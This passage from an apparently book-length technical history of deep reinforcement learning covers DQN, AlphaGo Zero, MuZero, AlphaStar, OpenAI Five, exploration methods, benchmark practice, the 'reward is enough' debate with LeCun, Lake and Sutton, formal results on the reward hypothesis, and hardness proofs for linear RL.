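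The target network also slows learning, because a newly discovered reward can't affect other estimates until the next refresh. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) computed targets from the current network instead. It kept the older copy only as a check, skipping any update that would move an estimate further from the copy's estimate when the two were already far apart.

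DQN changed the objective as well. During training, it counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1, which let the same settings work for games with very different scores. But it also made a 1,000-point reward worth no more to the agent than a 10-point one.

Training took 10 million frames per game, or about 46 hours of play at 60 frames a second. The 2015 version used about 38 days of play. The human players whose scores researchers use for comparison had about two hours with each game.

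### Training on the results of search

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. One network learned to predict human experts' moves from millions of examples, then improved by policy gradient in games against itself. A second network learned to predict the winner. Monte Carlo tree search used the first network to select which moves to examine and the second to evaluate the resulting positions.

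AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented in 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves and knew only the rules. Its single network outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of the result. Before each move in a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 simulations guided by the network. It records $\pi_a$, the share of simulations that tried move $a$, and later $z$, the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

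$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The first term improves the prediction of the winner. The second brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.1, but the search finds a strong reply to A and uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on B. The target for B is then 0.75. After many such corrections, the network gives B a high probability before any search, so the next search starts from better moves and can look further ahead.

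After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, a program with a similar design that also used human data, by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate experts. That network was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training. The final network still relied on search during play, and without it, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

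Superhuman play is still far from optimal play. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to play against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that uses methods similar to AlphaGo Zero's. Their program won more than 97% of its games by exploiting a blind spot in KataGo's play, although it was otherwise a weak player.

The search in AlphaGo Zero relies on the rules to work out what each move leads to. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced, learns a substitute for them in three parts:

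1. A representation function turns recent observations into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state.
3. A prediction function outputs move probabilities and a value for any hidden state.

MuZero's search runs entirely on hidden states. The model is trained only to predict rewards, values and move probabilities up to five steps ahead, so it can leave out anything on the screen that doesn't affect them. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it at Go. MuZero was still given a list of legal moves for the actual position on the board. On Atari, it beat the human reference on 51 of 57 games.

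To measure how much search contributed, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training targets with Q-learning on the game Ms. Pac-Man. The agent learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. Once trained, though, MuZero played Atari games well even without search, and more than about 100 simulations per move brought no further gain, so the network had already learned most of what search could find.

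### StarCraft, Dota and human help

StarCraft II offers about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, hides much of the map and requires thousands of decisions per game. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players, and that reinforcement learning then raised it above 99.8%. HotHardware's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* reported that 50 to 100 people could still beat it.

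Human games also shaped AlphaStar's reinforcement learning. Training penalized the agent when its action probabilities moved away from those of the network that imitated human players, and sometimes gave it extra reward for building things in the same order as a human player had. Vinyals and colleagues explain that this was necessary because an agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft, which it can't yet use well. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct decisions needed to make aircraft worthwhile.

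They tested this in shorter training runs on one map. The full method reached a rating of 1,540, imitation alone 936, and reinforcement learning without any human data 149. The game's easiest built-in opponent rates 418, and a player that does nothing rates 0. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but the contrast with AlphaGo Zero is large. In Go, there are only about 250 moves to choose from, and search over exact rules reliably finds better ones than the network's first choice. AlphaStar had no such search, and human games gave it strategies it would otherwise have had to discover by chance.

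OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game between teams of five, without training on human games, but it had other human help. The goal was to win, but a game lasts about 20,000 steps, so Berner, Brockman and colleagues (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) also rewarded the program for things such as collecting resources. They chose these rewards using their own knowledge of the game and describe them as important for success. Hand-written rules determined which items the program bought, and it received the state of the game as data instead of reading the screen. It supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

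In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, though 29 teams beat it. It learned with PPO, an existing policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. OpenAI (2019) had expected to need new algorithms but found that the main requirement was scale. The program played for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told The Verge in 2018 that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours to become a professional, so the program needed roughly 20,000 to 33,000 times as much playing time.

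| System | Result | Agent's experience | Human experience, for comparison | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2013) | Beat an expert on 3 of 7 Atari games | 46 hours per game | About 2 hours per game | Rewards clipped to 1 or −1 |
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol | Millions of expert moves, then self-play | 180,000 games, at ten a day for 50 years | Human games; known rules |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Beat AlphaGo 100–0 | 4.9 million games | As for AlphaGo | Known rules |
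| AlphaStar (2019) | Above 99.8% of ranked players | 971,000 human games, then about 1,100 years per agent | 3.3 years, at eight hours a day for ten years | Human games; rewards for following human build orders |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Beat the world champions 2–0 | 45,000 years | 1.4 to 2.3 years | Shaped rewards; scripted purchases; 17 heroes |
| MuZero (2019) | Matched AlphaZero; beat the human reference on 51 of 57 Atari games | 10.6 years per Atari game | About 2 hours per Atari game | Legal moves at the current position in board games |

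The years are years of continuous play. HotHardware gives 200 years for AlphaStar, but the figures from Vinyals and colleagues work out to about 1,100. Each agent's learner processed 50,000 steps a second for 44 days and used each step twice, and a step lasted about 0.37 seconds. The human figures leave out what people already know when they start an Atari game, such as what a ladder, a key and a skull are.

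### Rewards that agents never found

MuZero scored below the human reference on six Atari games, and on those it failed almost completely. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key before scoring anything. The human reference is 4,753 points, and MuZero scored 0 after 20 billion frames. In Pitfall it also scored 0, against a human reference of 6,464. As in the earlier row of 20 rooms, random actions hardly ever reach the reward. Robots face the same problem. In a simulation where a robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, PPO collected no reward in a billion frames.

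Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argued that agents explore poorly because they forget how to reach promising places and explore so much on the way back that they rarely arrive. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping screens that look alike when shrunk. It repeatedly picks one, returns to it by reloading a saved simulator state, and explores from there with random actions. A network then learns to reproduce the best routes with some randomness added.

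Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge. With extra information about rooms, positions and keys, it averaged 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. It also solved the shelf task 99% of the time. But an agent can't reload an earlier moment outside a simulator, so Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns to return to a chosen situation.

Agent57, from DeepMind, was the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games, as Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, reported. It adds a bonus for novelty to the game's own reward:

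$$r = r_{\text{game}} + \beta\, r_{\text{novelty}}$$

One network learns 32 policies with different values of $\beta$ and different discount factors, from 0.99 to 0.9999. A bandit algorithm chooses the policy for each run. The higher discount factors help in games such as Skiing, where the penalty for a missed gate arrives only at the end. The novelty bonus is a crude substitute for the value of information in a Bayes-optimal plan, because it rewards the agent for seeing something unfamiliar whether or not it can use what it learns.

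Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or 41 years of play, to pass the human reference on every game. Ecoffet and colleagues say Agent57's tests were easier than theirs because the games were mostly deterministic. By 2022 Kapturowski and colleagues had cut the number of frames needed to 390 million, or 75 days of play. Sparse reward was no longer a barrier on Atari, but people still needed far less play than agents.

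### New levels and new random seeds

Atari agents train and test on the same games, so their scores don't show how little of their skill carries over to new situations. In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. Agents that trained on a small number of levels did much worse on unseen ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In 2021 Ankesh Anand and colleagues beat the previous best results on Procgen with a version of MuZero that also learned to predict its observations. The same approach helped less when a robot arm had to learn new tasks rather than new layouts of a familiar one.

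OpenAI Five had similar trouble with new heroes. When OpenAI expanded the pool to 25 heroes, several weeks of training brought the program to about the 95th percentile of players with them. It wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match with OG.

Other doubts concerned the experiments themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one policy-gradient algorithm, TRPO, ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each. The two learning curves differed so much that a standard test gave $p = 0.0016$, which researchers would normally take as strong evidence that one algorithm was better. Results also varied between published implementations of TRPO, and three with the same size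 of network had average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205 on this task.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Five is still common, but researchers now report the uncertainty more carefully. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for example, uses five runs on each of ten games and pools them into an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) with a 95% confidence interval. One lucky run affects this mean much less than it would a plain average of five.

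### Two hours of play

In 2019 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues proposed a test that gives agents about as much practice as the human players had. Atari 100k allows 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, or 1.85 hours of play. Researchers express each score as

$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

so 0% is random play and 100% is the human reference.

EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues built from MuZero in 2021, was the first agent to exceed 100% on both the mean and the median. One change was to train the model so that its predicted hidden state matches the one computed from the actual next screen, so every frame provides a training signal, even without a reward. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* named EfficientZero's successor, EfficientZero V2, as the record holder.

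Most other designs pass 100% only on the mean, not the median. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 156.6% and a median of 71.3% for its agent, against 125% and 49% for DreamerV3, a widely used agent that also learns a model of its world. A few easy games raise the mean well above the median. For example, the agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) scores 75 at Boxing and 1,183 at Alien. Under the reference scores listed in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), these are 624% and 14%, which average 319%.

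Alien is still hard to learn quickly. The best of the four methods compared in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) averages 1,204 points after two hours of play, against a human score of 7,128. MuZero reached 741,813 on the same game, but with 50,000 times as many frames.

The test is also easier for agents than it looks. Kapturowski and colleagues point out that a small budget encourages researchers to focus on games that are easy to explore, and the 26 games leave out Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. The human reference isn't a high standard of play either. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead compares agents with human world records, capping the score for each game, and the best agent averages about 77%.

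Learning from less experience usually takes more computation. On one graphics card, an agent called DIAMOND needs 75 hours to learn from less than two hours of playing the game Breakout. EMERALD, the agent in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, needs 17 hours.

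## The argument over whether reward is enough (2016 to 2023)

DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent practised each game for about 38 days, roughly 460 times as long as the people it was compared with. Researchers disagreed about the reason for such gaps. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, blamed the reward because it carries little information. The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and his colleagues thought the agents lacked knowledge that infants already have. Richard Sutton wanted researchers to build less knowledge into their agents. In 2021, he and three DeepMind colleagues argued that maximising reward could be enough to produce general intelligence.

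### A few bits of reward

At the 2016 NIPS machine learning conference, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. Synced, a technology news site, quoted him as saying that most of the cake is unsupervised learning, in which a machine learns from unlabelled data. Supervised learning, which uses human labels, is the icing, and RL is the cherry.

In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) estimated that a reward gives the learner a few bits of information, and only on some trials, while a label gives 10 to 10,000 bits and predicting the next frames of a video gives millions. For example, the Atari agent DQN received a reward of −1, 0 or 1, which carries at most 1.6 bits, while each new frame had 7,056 pixels, or about 56,000 bits at eight bits a pixel. The reward usually carries far less than its maximum. If an agent succeeds once in a million trials, it learns about 0.00002 bits from an average trial, because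 it can predict nearly every outcome.

LeCun also quoted an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and a person lives for about $10^9$ seconds, so there are about 100,000 synapses to set for every second of life. Hinton concluded that only the senses supply enough data.

This argument has weak points. The number of synapses doesn't measure how much information a brain needs, and artificial networks with more weights than training examples often work well on new data. Many of the bits in a video, such as those that record the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, are also useless for deciding what to do. LeCun himself called the bits from prediction "unreliable" in his slides.

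Computation can also make up for a sparse reward. The results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games contained at most 4.9 million bits, but its search also produced a training target for every move. The program had the rules of Go, which determine the best move, so it needed more computation rather than more information. LeCun's argument is much stronger for a robot or an animal that must learn how its world works.

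LeCun didn't want to abandon RL, and his own laboratory did research on it. But he thought that RL without a model of the world worked in games but not in reality. He recommended Dyna, a design Sutton had published in 1991, in which an agent learns a model and tries out actions in the model before taking them.

### Planning with a world model

LeCun (2019) renamed the base of the cake "self-supervised learning" and kept the numbers. In an April 2022 talk, he showed the cake again and then presented a design for a complete agent (LeCun, 2022). *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), released that June, describes the design in full. In it, he asks how an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and suggests that people already have a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen. A new driver knows enough physics to slow down before a bend, while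 a self-driving system might need thousands of RL trials to learn this.

His agent would choose an action in five steps:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to.
4. A cost module gives the predicted states a number, which is higher for worse outcomes. Part of this module is fixed and measures things like pain and hunger. Another part learns to predict future costs.
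5. The actor changes its proposal to reduce the predicted cost, carries out the first action and starts again.

Suppose a robot throws a ball at a target 10 metres away. The ball travels 2 metres for each unit of force, and the cost is the square of the distance by which it misses. For a force of 3, the robot's model predicts a cost of 16. The model also gives the slope of the cost, −16 per unit of force, so the robot can calculate before throwing that more force would reduce the cost. A robot with no model has to throw once to measure the cost of 16, then again with a different force to find out whether more or less force is better. If it has seven joints to adjust, it has to test a change to each one.

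LeCun's world model would learn mainly by watching, as infants do when they learn that hidden objects still exist. It would predict a compressed description of the next state rather than every pixel, so it could leave out irrelevant details such as leaves. MuZero had already planned with a learned model that ignored irrelevant details, but it learned what to keep from rewards, values and search results. LeCun wanted his model to learn from observations, before the agent had any particular task.

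LeCun's agent still minimises a single number over the long run, and he describes a cost as a negative reward. So he objected to using reward as the main source of learning, not to the objective of RL. In 2022 his design was only a proposal. He left open whether such a model could learn from video, and called the module that would divide a task into subgoals the most mysterious part.

### Built-in knowledge and the bitter lesson

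*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2017) used the Atari game Frostbite as a test case. The player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes while avoiding animals and other hazards. People understand the game within minutes and can switch to a new goal straight away, such as losing as fast as possible or getting close to 300 points without going over. DQN learns values for one goal, so it would have to train again for each new one.

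Lake and his co-authors attributed this difference to what they called "start-up software". Infants expect objects to persist and not to pass through each other, and they treat other people as having goals. People also build causal explanations, combine familiar parts into new concepts and use earlier learning to learn faster. The argument doesn't require all of this to be inborn, only that people already have it when they start playing Frostbite.

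Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew the opposite advice from the history of AI. Researchers keep building their own understanding into programs, which helps at first. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it eventually win. His examples were:

- chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997 after most researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game;
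- Go, where search and self-play succeeded about 20 years later;
- speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract;
- computer vision, where neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things. He thought space, objects and other agents were too complex to describe by hand, so he would leave them to the learner. Lake and his co-authors, by contrast, wanted machines to understand objects and other agents from the start.

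Sutton's examples are good evidence about performance, but they don't show that general methods learn from as little experience as people do. In each case, researchers had large amounts of data or a simulator that needed little computation. Cheaper computing doesn't let a robot get an hour of practice in a real kitchen in less than an hour. The examples also don't show that learning from reward works better than learning from prediction, since the speech and vision systems learned mainly from recorded data. The vision networks also kept some built-in structure. Sutton mentions convolution, which applies the same detector everywhere in an image, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each corner.

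The two positions are compatible if a machine can learn the start-up knowledge from data before it begins the task. Lake and his co-authors would then be right that fast learners need this knowledge, and Sutton would be right that machines should learn it from data.

### The argument of "Reward is enough"

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that intelligence, with all the abilities that belong to it, is a means of getting as much reward as possible. Their argument has roughly five steps:

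1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. A reward can represent a wide variety of goals.
3. In a rich environment, earning a high reward requires many abilities. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves.
4. An agent that is good at maximising reward in such an environment will therefore have those abilities, even if nobody trained them separately.
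5. The most general way to become good at it is to learn by trial and error. A powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment should therefore become generally intelligent.

The reward can be simple. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually start a pebble-collecting company.

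This argument contains three claims that need different evidence: that reward maximisation could explain intelligence, that it would be enough in principle to produce intelligence, and that a practical agent could become intelligent this way in a reasonable time.

Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks (*Building artificial intelligence*, 2021), called the reward-is-enough proposal "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that Silver and colleagues offered repeated assertions instead of specific evidence. The proposal risks being circular, because some reward can be found to fit any behaviour. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are making a stronger claim, that the abilities associated with intelligence arise from simple rewards that nobody designed to produce them. But a complex world doesn't always require intelligence. Bacteria live in the same world as people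 and reproduce very successfully without language or planning. Silver and colleagues could reply that they count an agent's body as part of its environment, so a bacterium faces a different problem. To explain intelligence, they would then have to say in advance which environments require it, and they give no general test for this.

**Sufficiency in principle.** Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that succeeds at maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". If a high reward requires some ability, such an agent has that ability by definition. The claim is therefore plausible for the pebble collector, since a perfect one would use every means available. But it doesn't follow that anyone can build the agent.

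Silver and colleagues present the hypothesis that reward is enough as a conjecture, and "do not offer any theoretical guarantee on the sample efficiency" of RL agents. How fast and how far abilities develop depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions built into it. They add that learning will fail in some artificial environments. They argue that an agent that can keep improving its reward must ultimately acquire every ability its environment repeatedly demands. However, this argument gives no time limit, and an agent may stop improving. A pebble collector that does well by walking along the beach would have to take thousands of correct steps towards founding a company before it gained any extra pebbles. Random exploration would almost never find that route, just as it almost never found the first key in Montezuma's Revenge.

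Most of the evidence from working agents in "Reward Is Enough" comes from games, with some from robots that learned to grip objects. The paper cites AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward that came only at the end of each game. This shows that one reward can produce several abilities, at least when the rules are fixed and the agent can easily practice without limit.

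### What "enough" means

Silver and colleagues also answer the objection that reward carries too little information. An agent can use other signals to maximise reward, by learning value estimates, predicting observations, planning with a model and watching other agents. But prediction can't be enough by itself, because it doesn't determine which action to take. They think imitation is limited too, since recordings of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine.

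LeCun replied in 2022 that if most of an agent's parameters are trained by predicting observations, reward plays a relatively minor role and is "clearly not enough". The two sides were describing similar machines but meant different things by "enough". Silver and colleagues meant that reward is the agent's only goal and everything else it learns serves that goal, whereas LeCun counted reward as enough only if it could also supply most of the training. Reward would be enough in the first sense, but not the second, for an agent that learned a world model from a million hours of video and then used it to maximise reward.

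The remaining practical disagreement was about how much an agent should learn before it acts. LeCun wanted it to learn as much as possible by observation before taking expensive or dangerous actions, while Silver and colleagues put more weight on interaction, which lets an agent correct its own mistakes and find behaviour that isn't in any data set.

### Can one number express every goal?

The second step of the argument draws on an older idea of Sutton's, the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents have several conflicting objectives and should receive a separate reward for each.

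Suppose a kitchen robot can choose among three plans for the day. The first scores 10 for cleaning and 0 for cooking, the second scores 0 for cleaning and 10 for cooking, and the balanced plan scores 4 for each. If the robot's reward is a weighted average of the two scores, one of the first two plans always earns at least 5, while the balanced plan always earns 4. No choice of weights makes the balanced plan best, even if the owner wants some of both every day. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores does make it best, because the balanced plan then earns 4 and the others earn 0. But the robot can't calculate this reward from its latest action alone, because the reward depends on everything the robot did that day.

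Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with separate rewards can adapt faster when priorities change, because it has already been learning about each objective. This would help with the changes of goal in Frostbite. They accept that one reward could produce knowledge, imitation and basic language, and that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, but they think it more practical to design these directly. They also worry about safety, and compare the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more.

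*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current step. One example is always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent has to choose a different action in each state.

Suppose the agent alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. It may press red in the first room and blue in the second, or the reverse, but it mustn't press the same colour in both. With a Markov reward, the return is the sum of what the agent earns in each room, so

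$$V(\text{red, blue}) + V(\text{blue, red}) = V(\text{red, red}) + V(\text{blue, blue})$$

Added together, the two acceptable policies earn the same four rewards as the two unacceptable ones: red and blue in the first room, and red and blue in the second. So the acceptable policies can't both be better than the two unacceptable ones. The problem disappears if the state includes the last colour pressed, because the designer can then reward each change of colour.

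Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a task in a known, finite environment, or shows that none exists. In their tests on small random environments, some tasks were inexpressible under nearly all the conditions they tried, so the failures aren't limited to specially constructed examples.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a goal reduces to a Markov reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that the reduction works if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

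- **Completeness:** given any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a chance of an apple to the same chance of a banana, if the alternative prize is the same.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
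- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on the histories.

If all five hold, there is a value $u$ for every history such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is a step $t$ followed by a history $h$. The value is the reward for the step plus the discounted value of the rest, as in Bellman's equation, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

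The task with two buttons breaks the last condition. Whichever button the agent presses first, the other becomes the better second press, but a factor between 0 and 1 can't reverse a preference. The first four conditions alone still guarantee that a reward function exists, but it may depend on the agent's whole history, which the agent or its designer would then have to remember.

Some goals that seem reasonable break the other conditions. Suppose a delivery robot should earn as much as possible while causing at most 1 unit of damage a day on average. A fast route earns 3 but causes 2 units of damage, which is over the limit, so a slow route that earns 1 and causes none is better. If a coin toss keeps the robot at home half the time, the fast route causes 1 unit on average, which is allowed, and earns 1.5, while the slow route earns 0.5. The fast route is now better, and this reversal violates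 independence. A rule that puts safety above any amount of speed violates continuity.

Bowling and colleagues therefore neither confirm nor refute the reward hypothesis, but anyone who rejects it has to say which of their conditions a sensible goal may break. The limits they found, like those found by Abel and colleagues, matter a great deal to a designer who wants a particular behaviour, but they weaken "Reward is enough" less. Silver and colleagues need only one reward that an agent can't maximise without becoming intelligent, not a reward for every possible goal. That reward could be as simple as a count of the pebbles an agent collects.

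### Evolution as an example

Natural selection looks like an example of this. Silver and colleagues suggest that reproductive success can be seen as a reward that drove natural intelligence to emerge, with mutation and gene mixing as the method of maximising it. If so, one simple measure of success has already produced human-level intelligence.

The obvious objection is that no engineer can run as many trials as evolution did. Life has existed for more than 3.5 billion years, about a hundred million times Hinton's $10^9$ seconds, and in 1998 the microbiologist William Whitman and his colleagues estimated that about $5 \times 10^{30}$ bacteria and similar cells are alive at any time. But evolution's trials aren't a good estimate of how many an engineer would need, because evolution wasn't searching for intelligence and mutations are random, while a learning algorithm can calculate how to change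 each weight. Evolution's success also isn't a good guide to the odds that such a search will produce intelligence, because nobody would be here to discuss the question if it had failed.

Vamplew and colleagues point out that evolution also gave animals many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, which guide learning long before an animal reproduces. Each brain therefore doesn't have to learn from reproductive success. Evolution gave animals inborn abilities too. Silver and colleagues accept that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn.

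The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, which is far too little to specify each of the brain's $10^{14}$ synapses. It could still hold much of the start-up knowledge that Lake and his co-authors describe. A person who learns Frostbite in a few minutes is using that inherited knowledge and years of watching the world. Evolution is therefore better evidence that reward can be enough over billions of years than that an agent starting with only reward could learn as fast as a child.

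## Hardness proofs for agents that generalise (2020 to 2026)

"Reward is enough" gave no guarantee about how much experience or computation an agent would need. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days on 128,000 processors to play Dota 2. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether better algorithms could avoid such requirements. No agent can store a table with one entry for every state of the game, so the answer depends on whether function approximation lets an agent escape the curse of dimensionality.

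### Why linear values looked easy

Theorists began with the simplest kind of formula. Suppose every state $s$ comes with $d$ known numbers, its features $\psi(s)$, and the optimal value is exactly a weighted sum of them:

$$V^*(s) = \theta_1\psi_1(s) + \cdots + \theta_d\psi_d(s)$$

In backgammon, the features could be the number of pieces on each point. The agent has to learn the weights $\theta$, but there are only $d$ of them, however many states the world has. Assuming an exact fit to the optimal values is generous, because the networks in working agents fit them only roughly.

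In supervised learning, finding the weights is linear regression. If a flat's price is an exact weighted sum of 20 features, the prices of 20 sufficiently different flats determine the weights, and a computer can find them in a few thousand arithmetic steps. Noisy prices require more examples, but the calculation is still fast.

An RL agent isn't given the optimal values. $V^*(s)$ is the return of the best policy from state $s$, but the agent only sees the returns of policies it has followed. To measure $V^*(s)$ directly, it would already have to act optimally from $s$ onwards.

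Even so, in 2021 Simon Du and colleagues showed that if $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are both linear, the number of samples an agent needs is polynomial in $d$ and doesn't depend on the number of states. Roughly, each piece of experience rules out weights that contradict Bellman's equation, and a moderate amount rules out all the weights that would lead to a bad policy. Finding weights that haven't been ruled out is harder, and the known algorithms took time exponential in $d$ or in the horizon $H$, the largest number of steps in a run.

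Keeping the amount of experience manageable also requires certain conditions. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that the method of Du and colleagues needs the features of every state and action in advance, while TensorPlan needs the number of actions to be small. When neither condition holds, the experience needed can grow exponentially with the smaller of $d$ and $H$.

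Theorists say a problem has a computational–statistical gap when the data determine the answer but no fast algorithm can compute it. For example, a page of encrypted text usually contains enough information to determine a short key, but finding it may require trying every possible key.

### A formula turned into an MDP

The 2022 paper proved that linear RL has such a gap unless NP = RP. This holds even with only two actions, and when rewards are random but each action leads to a fixed next state. It also holds even if the learner can query a simulator at any state and only has to find a policy whose value is within 1/4 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

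The proof starts from 3-SAT formulas that have either one solution or none. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani had shown in 1985 that a fast randomised algorithm for these formulas would give one for every 3-SAT formula. Kane and colleagues turn a formula with $v$ variables into a game:

1. A state consists of a value, true or false, for every variable, and the number $l$ of moves so far. At the start every variable is false.
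2. The game shows the agent the first clause that the current values break. The agent has three actions, one for each variable in that clause, and the variable it picks changes value. (A two-action version splits this choice into two steps.)
3. The game ends when the formula is satisfied or after $H = v^r$ moves, where $r$ is a setting that controls the difficulty.
4. The agent then receives a reward of 1 with probability $g$, and otherwise 0:

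$$g = \left(1 - \frac{l + D}{H + v}\right)^r$$

Here $D$ is the number of variables whose values still differ from the solution. If the formula has no solution, every reward is 0.

The solution satisfies the broken clause, so at least one of the clause's three variables has the wrong value. The agent can therefore always make a correct change, which raises $l$ by 1 and lowers $D$ by 1. A wrong change raises both by 1. The best policy makes only correct changes, which leave $l + D$ the same, so $V^*$ in any state is $g$ for the current $l$ and $D$.

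With 10 variables and $r = 2$, for example, $H$ is 100. If the solution makes four variables true, $V^*$ starts at $(1 - 4/110)^2$, or about 0.93. A correct change keeps it there, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.89. An agent that uses all 100 moves and still has four variables wrong gets a reward with probability 0.003.

To see why these values are linear, write true as $1$ and false as $-1$, with $w$ for the current values and $w^*$ for the solution. Then

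$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v - w_1w^*_1 - \cdots - w_vw^*_v\big)$$

so multiplying out $g$ gives a sum of products of at most $r$ entries of $w^*$, each with a coefficient that depends only on $w$ and $l$. The coefficients are the features, which anyone can compute, and the products are the unknown weights. There are at most $2v^r$ of them. With 100 variables and $r = 2$, this means at most 20,000 features for about $10^{30}$ combinations of values. The linear formula fits perfectly, but its weights spell out the solution.

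For large enough formulas, the best policy has a value above 1/2 and a failed run has a value of almost 0, so a policy within 1/4 of the best has to reach the solution. A fast learner would therefore be a fast 3-SAT solver, except that someone who uses the learner to solve a formula has to run the game without knowing the solution, and so can't calculate $D$ after a failed run.

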